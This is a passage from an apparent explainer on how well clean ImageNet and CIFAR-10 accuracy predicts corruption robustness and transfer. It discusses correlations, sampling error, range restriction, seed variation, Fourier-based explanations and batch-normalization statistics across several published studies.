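Clean ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with the robustness metrics. Average robustness and average transfer had a correlation of 0.73, and clean accuracy correlated with transfer at least as strongly. Clean accuracy was therefore a useful predictor of both robustness and transfer on these models, whereas in the CIFAR-10 sweep it was a useful predictor only of robustness.

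Djolonga and colleagues then asked whether robustness helps predict transfer beyond what clean accuracy already predicts. They subtracted each model's ImageNet accuracy from its average robustness and found that the remainder had a correlation of only 0.12 with transfer score. Subtraction is a rough way to remove the influence of clean accuracy, because it assumes that each extra point of clean accuracy goes with exactly one extra point of robustness. If the true ratio is different, the remainder partly reflects clean accuracy, which could raise or lower the correlation. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a model that is unusually robust for its clean accuracy to also transfer unusually well.

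The results behind this average differed between tasks. No metric predicted transfer well for the medical and satellite images or for the synthetic scenes, though clean accuracy was the best of them for the synthetic scenes. Some groups of models also transferred less well than their clean accuracy and robustness would suggest. One possible cause Djolonga and colleagues mention is that the method a network uses to keep its internal values on a steady scale can affect transfer in ways unrelated to robustness.

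The main difference from the CIFAR-10 sweep is that the ImageNet models varied in training data, size and training method. More data and larger models tend to improve clean accuracy, robustness and transfer together, which makes all three correlated. In a separate experiment, Djolonga and colleagues trained a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of 1 million, and for ten times as many steps. This cut its errors on the shifted test sets by 20 to 30%. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, Chou and colleagues held the training data fixed and changed only the training settings within each design. There is no obvious reason why a learning rate that works slightly better on CIFAR-10 would also produce better features for recognizing tulips.

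### Sampling error and repeated seeds

Part of the variation in clean accuracy is luck with the test images. If a network's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 93% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. This error weakens a correlation, multiplying it by $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + e^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the networks' true accuracies and $e$ is the standard error.

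If networks are spread evenly from 88% to 95% accuracy, their standard deviation is about 2 points, and sampling error would lower a true correlation of 0.95 only to 0.94. If they cover a single point of accuracy, the standard deviation is about 0.29 points, and the same correlation would fall to about 0.71. Sampling error therefore can't explain much in the sweep as a whole, but it may weaken the correlation for a design whose networks all scored within about a point of each other.

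This calculation treats the chance error in each network's score as independent, which overstates the problem. The networks were tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. Only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. The buyer's networks, with accuracies of 94.1% and 94.6%, make 590 and 540 errors. If 350 of those errors are on the same images, the networks disagree on 430 images, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.21 points. With separate test sets it would be about 0.33. The half-point gap is 2.4 standard errors with a shared test set but only 1.5 with separate ones, so a shared test can give fairly good evidence of a real difference that separate tests would leave in doubt.

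Smaller tests are much less precise. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 95.3% (95% confidence interval 94.0% to 96.3%). That interval is about a third as wide as the range of accuracies in the sweep of Chou and colleagues. The same classifier scored 76.4% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. A second classifier scored 79.5% on clean images and 41.8% on the corrupted ones. The clean scores differ by almost 16 points, so the uncertainty doesn't affect which classifier ranks first. If they differed by half a point, the ranking would be close to a guess.

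The number of networks also limits what the correlations can show. The poster by Chou and colleagues marks a correlation as statistically significant when a value that far from zero would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 48 independent networks, the usual 5% standard requires an $r$ of about 0.28 in either direction. But each set of 48 contains 16 combinations of settings, each repeated with three seeds. If the three seeds give almost the same result, the set has closer to 16 independent points, and $r$ has to reach about 0.50.

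By that stricter standard, the AdamW results for VGG-19 (0.41) and DenseNet-121 (0.45) are no longer significant, and the result for EfficientNet-B0 (0.51) is borderline. The positive correlation for ResNet-18 with AdamW remains clearly significant, as do the large negative ones for VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet with SGD. The safest reading is that clean accuracy can be a clearly useful or clearly misleading predictor, depending on how the networks were made, and that several of the middling values are uncertain.

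### A narrow range of accuracies

A correlation also depends on how widely the networks' clean accuracies are spread. Suppose that accuracy after the shift follows a straight line in clean accuracy, with slope $b$, plus a random scatter with standard deviation $\tau$. If the clean accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

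If the slope is 1 and the scatter is 3.3 points, $r$ is 0.95 in a broad survey where clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. In a narrow set with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what an even spread from 88% to 95% would give, $r$ is 0.52. It falls only because the differences in clean accuracy are smaller relative to the scatter, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

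The same formula gives the effect on other correlations:

| $r$ in the broad set | Half the spread | A fifth of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The last row is relevant to the disagreement about transfer. A correlation of 0.73, like the one Djolonga and colleagues found between robustness and transfer, would fall to 0.21 in a set with a fifth of the spread. That is close to the 0.17 for ResNet-18 with SGD in the CIFAR-10 sweep, so the two results could describe much the same relation, measured over a wide range and a narrow one. The 0.99 that Kornblith and colleagues found for probes on 16 ImageNet networks is harder to reconcile with 0.17, because the spread would have to be about a fortieth as wide for range restriction alone to explain the drop.

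The lower correlation is often the relevant one for someone choosing a network. Most people choose among several good networks rather than between one with 60% clean accuracy and one with 95%, so a correlation from a broad survey will overstate how useful clean accuracy is to them.

Restricting the range of clean accuracy in this way can shrink a correlation toward zero, but it can't turn a positive one negative, because the slope $b$ stays the same. It therefore doesn't explain the correlations of −0.96 for VGG-19 and −0.89 for MobileNet. Among those networks the line slopes downward, so the ones with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have worse features for CIFAR-100.

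A narrow range of clean accuracies cannot by itself explain why clean accuracy predicted performance on corrupted images so much better than performance on new classes. The SGD networks had the same clean accuracies in both comparisons, so the spread $\sigma$ was the same. If the slope and scatter had also been the same, the two correlations would have been equal, so the two tests must have differed in slope or scatter. A narrow range can make the effect of such a difference look larger. For example, correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 in a broad set of networks become 0.81 and 0.38 at a fifth of the spread.

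## Across many models, how closely does accuracy on corrupted images follow clean accuracy?

Chou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep covered only a few designs and a narrow range of clean accuracies. Surveys of more varied models better show how strong the relation between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images can be, and where it fails.

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, they tested seven networks that had seen only clean ImageNet images in training. Both of their summary measures give AlexNet a score of 100%, and lower is better:

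| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

Across these networks, clean error has a correlation of 0.93 with mCE, which measures total error on corrupted images, but −0.14 with relative mCE, which measures only the error that corruptions add. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher overall accuracy explains most of the improvement on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet, and that robustness in itself barely changed.

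Even with a correlation of 0.93, a network with lower clean error sometimes has a higher mean corruption error (mCE), as VGG-19 does compared with ResNet-18. Averaging over corruptions also hides large differences between them. Brightness changes add about 8 points to ResNet-50's error rate and 13 to AlexNet's, while the elastic corruption adds about 31 points to ResNet-50's and 21 to AlexNet's.

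The claim that robustness barely changed depends partly on how one measures the loss. Gaussian noise cuts AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 11.4% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 29%. Here are three ways to compare those losses:

| Effect of Gaussian noise | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 45 | 47 |
| Corrupted accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 20% | 38% |
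| Drop on the probit scale | 1.37 | 1.26 |

ResNet-50 looks slightly less robust by the first measure, nearly twice as robust by the second and slightly more robust by the third. Subtracting percentages favours weak networks because they have fewer points to lose, and AlexNet has only 56.5. Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy favours strong networks. For example, if two networks both drop by 1 on the probit scale, one with a clean accuracy of 84.1% keeps 59% of it, while one with 99.4% keeps 94%.

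Someone who only needs correct labels can ignore all three and compare accuracy on corrupted images directly. The choice among them matters for researchers who want to know whether a design handles corruption better than expected from its clean accuracy.

Some later designs improved relative robustness. ResNeXt-50's clean error is 22.9%, 1 point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower and its relative mCE is 88.6%. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4%). Hendrycks and Dietterich found that making such networks larger improved robustness much more than clean accuracy. Their finding that relative robustness barely changed therefore applies to models from AlexNet to ResNet, not to image classifiers in general.

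### Nearly 1,900 models trained on CIFAR-10

Miller and colleagues trained 1,895 models on CIFAR-10, from linear classifiers on raw pixels to large convolutional networks. They ran almost 40,000 tests on CIFAR-10-C, including tests of checkpoints saved during training. For each corruption, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy on the corrupted images to clean accuracy, with both on the probit scale.

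The quality of the fit varied greatly between corruptions:

| Corruption | $R^2$ | $r$ | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (790 models) | 0.990 | 0.995 | 97% |
| Brightness (519 models) | 0.940 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic, spatter, saturation | above 0.94 | above 0.97 | above 92% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 0.66 | 73% |

The last column uses the same approximate formula as the table of results for new classes in the CIFAR-10 sweep. The percentages would be lower for two similar networks. If the clean accuracies were spread over only a fifth of the range, the narrower range alone would lower the correlations to about 0.89 for fog, 0.62 for brightness and 0.17 for Gaussian noise.

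Miller and colleagues present the eight corruptions with close fits as a selection, so some of the others may also have fairly good fits. But they report that several corruptions show no linear trend. The eight include none of the four noise corruptions and only one of the five blurs, defocus blur.

Across a wide range of models, clean accuracy is a good guide to accuracy under defocus blur, but a worse guide to accuracy on noisy images. It is therefore more useful to a buyer worried about an out-of-focus lens than to one whose cheap camera produces noisy images in poor light.

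Accuracy on noisy images can still follow clean accuracy closely, depending on the kind of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes each colour value independently. Miller and colleagues also tried noise of similar strength with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, so that values that tend to vary together in the images also tended to change together in the noise. $R^2$ rose from 0.44 with ordinary noise to 0.93 with this noise, as a simple theory in the same paper predicts.

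### Do training settings move a model off the line?

For fog, Miller and colleagues checked whether the way they trained a model changed its position relative to the line. They trained linear classifiers on pixels and on random features, and ResNets with 18 to 101 layers. They varied the strength of regularization for all three kinds of model, and the learning rate and momentum for the ResNets. They also tested each ResNet after each of 350 passes through the training data, and retrained the models on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images.

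All of these changes moved models along the line but not away from it, and $R^2$ stayed above 0.99. A ResNet halfway through training did about as well on foggy images as a fully trained model of another kind with the same clean accuracy. So the link between clean accuracy and fog accuracy does not come only from comparing old designs with new ones.

However, this experiment used extreme ranges, with weight decay, for example, running from 0.00001 to 100,000, so the set must have included some very poor classifiers. The experiment shows that a ResNet with 60% clean accuracy will do worse in fog than one with 90%, but it is much weaker evidence about two well-trained ResNets half a point apart. The checkpoints also aren't independent evidence, because a network changes little from one pass to the next. The experiment covered only one corruption, and its fit is exceptionally close.

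When Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on corrupted images against clean accuracy for ImageNet networks, the points for many corruptions fell closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than they had on CIFAR-10-C. They left the reason open. The two comparisons differ in image size, corruption strength and the networks tested, so they can't show which of these matters. A weak fit on CIFAR-10-C therefore doesn't rule out a strong one for the same corruption on larger photographs.

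### New photographs and new hospitals

Miller and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 models on clean photographs from four other datasets with the same or largely matching classes. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are attempts to repeat the way the original test set was built, while CINIC-10 and STL-10 take their images from other sources. $R^2$ was between 0.991 and 0.997 on all four. Clean accuracy therefore predicts accuracy on new clean photographs more reliably than it predicts accuracy under most kinds of corruption.

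Accuracy after a real change in equipment can be much harder to predict from clean accuracy. In Camelyon17-WILDS, models decide whether small patches of tissue images from several hospitals contain tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and that stains and photographs its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance level, and 95% on the new one. The $R^2$ between the two accuracies was only 0.40.

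Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs and still found an $R^2$ of only 0.39, so luck in individual runs was not the main cause of the weak fit. The fit may be weak partly because the patches come from very few samples, with only ten slides from the new hospital. To imitate this with pictures of airplanes and cats, Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images by altering just one or two photographs per class in many ways. The fit was very poor, and it improved as they used more photographs. A buyer who tests networks on many versions of a few pictures could be misled in the same way.

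Changes to training can also make clean accuracy a better predictor. When Miller and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training images to imitate the differences between hospitals, $R^2$ rose to 0.77, and averaging over ten runs raised it to 0.95. All of these models had fairly high accuracy at the familiar hospitals, so the relation may not extend to less accurate models.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

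*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) tests what happens among networks with nearly the same clean accuracy, which a survey of very different models can't show. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere.

The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection (JFT-300M), and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the seed and in how the researchers set the starting weights for fine-tuning. The table gives the mean accuracy of each set, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. All corruptions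 are at severity 5.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixellation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Two randomly chosen models from the ResNet-50s would differ by about 0.1 points on clean images and 2.7 points on pixellated ones. Sampling error can't explain the larger difference, because an accuracy near 20% on ImageNet's 50,000 test images has a standard error of only about 0.18 points, far below the standard deviation of 2.4 across the models. For brightness, the spread is barely larger than sampling error could produce, so the seed's effect ranges from very small to large depending on the corruption.

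The corruption with the widest spread was pixellation for ResNet-50 and contrast for BiT, so a larger network with more training data did not eliminate the spread.

Across the 50 networks, clean accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corruptions, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. With a sample of that size, a modest relation is still possible. But D'Amour and colleagues also found that the networks' clean accuracies differed by only about as much as one would expect if the errors were distributed among them at random. If those differences are mostly chance, they can't predict accuracy on corrupted images, even if the two accuracies are closely related across a wider set of networks. The stronger finding is that networks with nearly identical clean accuracy can differ widely on corrupted images.

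Performance on one corruption was also only weakly correlated with performance on another, so a seed that happens to produce a network that handles pixellation well may not help with motion blur.

In the same table, BiT is 10 points better than ResNet-50 on clean images, and its average is better on all four corruptions, by 12 to 42 points. Clean accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing between a BiT and a ResNet-50, but using it to choose among the 50 ResNet-50s would be picking almost at random. The close fits of Miller and colleagues are compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues because a line can fit hundreds of models with widely varying accuracy and still fail to separate a few with nearly the same clean accuracy.

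The effect of the seed is probably larger at severity 5 than on average across severities, because networks with the same clean accuracy have less room to differ on milder corruptions.

A similar problem appeared with real cameras. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, again changing only the random starting weights. The networks' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample could not easily explain the greater variation ($p = 0.007$).

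Variation between seeds can also make one method appear better than another when each is trained only once. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to estimate how much more evidence a claim of superiority needs once this variation is included.

### A survey of 326 ImageNet models

Most of these results are several years old, and image classifiers have changed since then. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 publicly available models on nine qualities, including clean accuracy and robustness to ImageNet-C. Its measure of robustness is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

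Across the models, most qualities tended to improve together. For example, larger training sets went with higher clean accuracy and higher robustness. For transformers, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part, training on a larger version of ImageNet raised average clean accuracy from 81% to 84% and the share of that accuracy kept on corrupted images from 69% to 75%. Some of this agreement comes from dividing by clean accuracy, which favours accurate models.

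Hesse and colleagues also matched groups of models to isolate the effect of design or training. Several of these comparisons show large differences in robustness that clean accuracy doesn't reveal:

| Comparison | Clean accuracy | Share kept on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks and transformers | 81% and 81% | 62% and 69% |
| Standard and semi-supervised training | 80% and 82% | 58% and 45% |
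| Standard training and the A1 recipe | 79% and 80% | 50% and 6% |
| Standard and vision-language models | 81% and 74% | 62% and 60% |

The comparison of convolutional networks with transformers is especially useful because the two groups had equal clean accuracy and similar numbers of parameters. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 50% accuracy on corrupted images for the convolutional networks and 56% for the transformers. Hesse and colleagues warn that they controlled other differences less closely here than in their other comparisons.

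Semi-supervised training, which uses both labelled and unlabelled images, was associated with higher clean accuracy but lower robustness. The evidence for lower robustness is weak because the association met only a loose significance threshold ($p < 0.2$).

The result for A1 is the most extreme and the hardest to believe. A1 combines 600 passes through the training images with data augmentation and an advanced optimizer. Its share of 6% means that these models labelled only about 5% of the corrupted images correctly, even though ImageNet-C includes mild corruptions that barely change a photograph. Two shorter versions of the recipe had similar shares, 6% and 4%. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes fit the training images too closely. If the figures are right, clean accuracy failed to predict accuracy on corrupted images for these models, but someone should repeat the test before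 anyone relies on the result.

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. They can classify an image by picking the class name that best matches it, without training on the task's labelled examples. In this survey, they kept about the same share of their clean accuracy on corrupted images as standard models did, and the difference was not statistically significant. But their clean accuracy was lower, so on average they labelled fewer corrupted images correctly, roughly 44% compared with 50%.

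They did much better on drawings, silhouettes and other images in unfamiliar styles, where their average accuracy was about as high as on clean photographs, while the standard models kept only 56% of their clean accuracy. Robustness to a change of style is therefore poor evidence of robustness to noise or blur.

Individual models can differ far more than these averages. CLIP-L/14, a vision-language model, and the standard ResNet-50 both have a clean accuracy of 76%. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, CLIP's accuracy is about 58% and ResNet-50's is about 39%, or 76% and 51% of their clean accuracy. CLIP has 17 times as many parameters and was trained on 400 million captioned web images, many of which may well have been noisy or blurred.

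Hesse and colleagues also found that the relations among the nine qualities changed within particular groups of models. Among convolutional networks, for example, models that were more robust to adversarial attacks tended to be less robust to corruption, while among transformers the two kinds of robustness improved together. A correlation across all 326 models may therefore not hold within a single family.

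Clean accuracy is a sensible first filter when the candidate networks are many points apart, particularly for conditions like fog or a change in brightness. It helps little in choosing between two networks that score 94.1% and 94.6%, and even less if the images will be noisy. In that case, a buyer can add noise to labelled photographs and test both networks on them, which requires no new labels or further training.

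## Why does clean accuracy track some corruptions and miss others?

A corruption turns some of a network's correct answers into errors and, less often, some of its errors into correct answers. If $A$ is clean accuracy, $f$ is the share of correct answers that the corruption spoils and $g$ is the share of errors that it happens to fix, accuracy on the corrupted images is

$$A(1-f) + (1-A)g$$

This formula is exact as long as the clean and corrupted tests use the same photographs, as they do in CIFAR-10-C. It can be rearranged as $g + (1-f-g)A$. If every network had the same $f$ and $g$, corrupted accuracy would be a linear function of $A$, so clean accuracy would predict it perfectly even if the corruption spoiled half of the answers. The prediction gets worse when $f$ varies between networks for reasons unrelated to $A$.

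Take two invented networks and set $g$ to 0.10 for both:

| Clean accuracy | Corrupted, if both have $f = 0.02$ | Corrupted, if $f$ is 0.50 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.6% | 48.0% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 64.0% |

The networks keep their order in the middle column, and the gap between them barely shrinks. Their order reverses in the last column because the first network loses half its correct answers and the second loses less than a third.

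Differences in $g$ matter much less among accurate networks. A network with 95% clean accuracy misclassifies only 5% of the images, so fixing half of those errors would add only 2.5 points. The question is therefore mostly why some corruptions spoil a similar share of every network's correct answers while others spoil very different shares.

One reason is the strength of the corruption. If a mild corruption spoils no more than 3% of any network's answers, the values of $f$ can't differ by more than 0.03. That difference is too small to reorder networks that are 5 points apart on clean images, but it can reorder the buyer's two networks. With $g$ at 0.10 and $f$ near 0.02, the network with 94.6% clean accuracy falls behind the one with 94.1% if its $f$ is half a percentage point higher.

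Strength can't be the whole explanation, because a severe corruption may still hurt all networks about equally. The type of damage matters too.

### A model in which accuracies stay on a line

Miller and colleagues analyse a simplified problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each image is a list of numbers $x$. In class +1, the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Class −1 has mean $-\mu$ and the same covariance. A linear classifier multiplies each number by its weight in $\theta$, adds the results to get $\theta^\top x$, and predicts the class from the sign of the total.

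For images of class +1, the total has mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$. The classifier is right whenever the total is positive, and class −1 is a mirror image of this. Its accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right)$$

The probit transform inverts $\Phi$, so probit accuracy equals the fraction inside. That fraction is the distance from the class mean to the boundary in standard deviations.

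Now suppose a shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$. The top of the fraction grows by a factor of $\alpha$ and the bottom by a factor of $\gamma$, so

$$\text{shifted probit accuracy} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma} \times \text{clean probit accuracy}$$

The factor $\alpha/\gamma$ does not depend on the weights $\theta$, so all linear classifiers lie on one straight line. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, for example, a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

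In the full version of the model, the shift also moves the means in a random direction, and each number varies independently by the same amount $\sigma$. This bends the line only slightly if there are many numbers per image, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular classifier's weights. If the random movement has length $\beta$ and there are $d$ numbers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a classifier's probit accuracy is off the line by no more than

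$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Miller and colleagues simulated a case with 100,000 numbers per example, where this limit is about 0.14 at 95% probability. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

The direction of the shift has to be random, or at least unrelated to the classifiers. When Miller and colleagues moved the means in the direction that most hurt one chosen classifier, that classifier fell far below the line. An adversarial attack does something similar, which is one reason clean accuracy can be a poor predictor of resistance to attacks.

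### Noise with a different shape

Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't rescale the covariance. It adds the same variance $s^2$ to every number, however much or little that number varied before. The ratio of noisy to clean probit accuracy becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2\|\theta\|^2 / \theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}$$

where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This ratio does depend on the weights, unless all the numbers vary independently and by equal amounts. Each classifier then has its own slope, and there is no longer a single line.

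Two features are enough to show the effect. In class +1, feature 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while feature 2 has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each mean is two standard deviations from the boundary, so a classifier that uses either feature alone has a clean accuracy of 97.7%.

Noise with a spread of 0.2 has less than half the spread of feature 1 but four times the spread of feature 2. Variances add, so the new spreads are $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.54$ and $\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.04} \approx 0.21$. The means are now 1.86 and 0.49 spreads from the boundary, which gives accuracies of 96.8% and 68.6%. Halving the contrast instead halves each feature's mean and spread together, so both accuracies stay the same.

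Classifiers can also combine the two features, which vary independently in this example:

| Classifier | Clean | Contrast halved | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Feature 2 only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 68.6% |
| Both, best weights for clean images | 99.8% | 99.8% | 82.6% |
| Both, with a penalty on large weights | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% |

The third classifier is the most accurate on clean images but does much worse than the first under noise. Feature 2 has very small values, so the third classifier gives it ten times the weight of feature 1 to make full use of it, and this large weight amplifies the noise. Using fragile information raises clean accuracy as long as the information is correct on clean images.

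The fourth classifier comes from ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights. It loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy but gains almost 15 points under noise. Miller and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 500 numbers, ten of which varied much less than the others. Only the classifiers with a strong penalty on the squared weights did well under noise, and penalizing the absolute size of the weights instead did not help.

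Dim light can combine both kinds of damage, since it weakens the signal and leaves the noise. Lower contrast was harmless by itself, but it makes noise more harmful. Halving the contrast before adding the same noise lowers the first two classifiers' accuracy to about 94% and 60%.

The model also explains why Miller and colleagues tried noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. Adding such noise rescales $\Sigma$, so it should restore the line. The fit was much closer than with ordinary noise.

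This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, because the networks were the same and the noise was similarly strong. It's weaker evidence for the model as a whole, because real images don't follow a normal distribution within each class and neural networks aren't linear in the pixels. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't yet explain why some real shifts, including fog and new sets of photographs, give such close linear trends.

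### Coarse structure and fine detail

In a photograph, the two features correspond roughly to coarse structure and fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and colour. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and make up textures and sharp edges. In natural photographs, the low frequencies are much stronger.

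Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this to explain why corruptions affect networks differently. They subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted copy and measured which frequencies made up the difference:

- Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. It is therefore weak compared with a photograph's coarse structure but strong compared with its fine detail.
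- Many kinds of blur remove or alter fine detail and leave most of the coarse structure in place.
- Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the coarse structure.

A network can get high clean accuracy from either fine detail or coarse structure. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. The networks reached over 50% accuracy on images containing only fine detail that people could barely see, and over 30% on images that looked like simple blobs of colour. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

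For CIFAR-10, they put a filter in front of a network and trained it on the filtered images. One network's low-pass filter kept only the lowest 15 × 15 of the 32 × 32 frequencies. Another network's high-pass filter removed only the very lowest ones. The two networks had similar clean accuracy but very different results on corrupted images, averaged here over the five severities:

| Test images | Low-pass network | High-pass network |
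|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Brightness | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| Pixellation | 91.6% | 62.3% |
| Shot noise | 74.5% | 53.7% |

The network with higher clean accuracy is also more accurate under brightness, fog and contrast corruptions, but it is less accurate under the other 12 corruptions in the test. When $g$ is 0.10, pixellation makes the low-pass network misclassify about 2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 34% for the high-pass network. For fog, the figures are 12% and 7%.

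A buyer with a slightly out-of-focus lens who chose the network with higher clean accuracy would lose about 25 points under Gaussian blur. These two networks are deliberately extreme, and ordinary networks probably differ less in how much they rely on fine detail, but they do differ. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured how strongly each frequency in an image affects a network's output, and found that the most influential frequencies depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

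### What frequency doesn't explain

This account doesn't easily explain defocus blur. Clean accuracy closely tracked accuracy under defocus blur across the many CIFAR-10 models that Miller and colleagues tested, even though blur removes fine detail and by this reasoning should hurt some networks much more than others, as noise does.

The two-feature example suggests that blur may lower most networks' accuracy by a similar amount, while the drop from noise depends on how heavily each network weights fine detail. Suppose a blur erases feature 2 completely. The classifier with the best weights for clean images still has feature 1, so its accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 97.7%. Noise lowers it to 82.6%, because a large weight on feature 2 amplifies noise but does no harm when the feature is zero. A classifier that used only feature 2 would drop to chance under the blur, but most training methods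 don't push networks to ignore coarse structure. The example is much simpler than a real network, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Yin and colleagues found more direct evidence against the frequency explanation when they trained a network on images with random noise that had the same strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. If only frequency mattered, the training should have raised it.

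Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, because most of a photograph's content is coarse. It may also matter that random waves can match the strength of the waves in fog without combining to look like fog. The frequency account is therefore more reliable for noise than for fog and contrast.

Contrast is also a problem for the Gaussian model. Halving it does no damage in the model, because the boundary is at zero and shrinking all the values never moves an image across it. But an ordinary network that Yin and colleagues tested had 96.3% accuracy on clean images and about 82% on low-contrast ones. Real networks contain constants that suit values of the usual size, many of them in batch normalization layers.

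### How corruption upsets stored statistics

In a convolutional network, each filter produces a map of values called a channel. A batch-normalization layer subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive values on the same scale. The layer calculates these statistics from the current batch of images during training, but afterward it normally uses stored estimates from the clean training images.

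Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but noise raises the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 2. Normalizing the noisy values with the stored clean-image statistics gives them a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, instead of 0 and 1. If a later layer responds only to values above 1, it responds about 50% of the time rather than 16%, assuming a normal distribution. Every later layer then receives inputs that differ in size from those it was trained on, and the errors can build up.

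Clean accuracy does not measure this problem, because the stored statistics are right for clean images. Two networks can have the same clean accuracy even if noise makes one network's stored statistics much less accurate than the other's.

Recalculating the batch normalization statistics from the corrupted images improves accuracy on them, without labels or changes to the weights. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 ready-made models they tried improved, typically by about 10 points of mean corruption error. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports a similar benefit.

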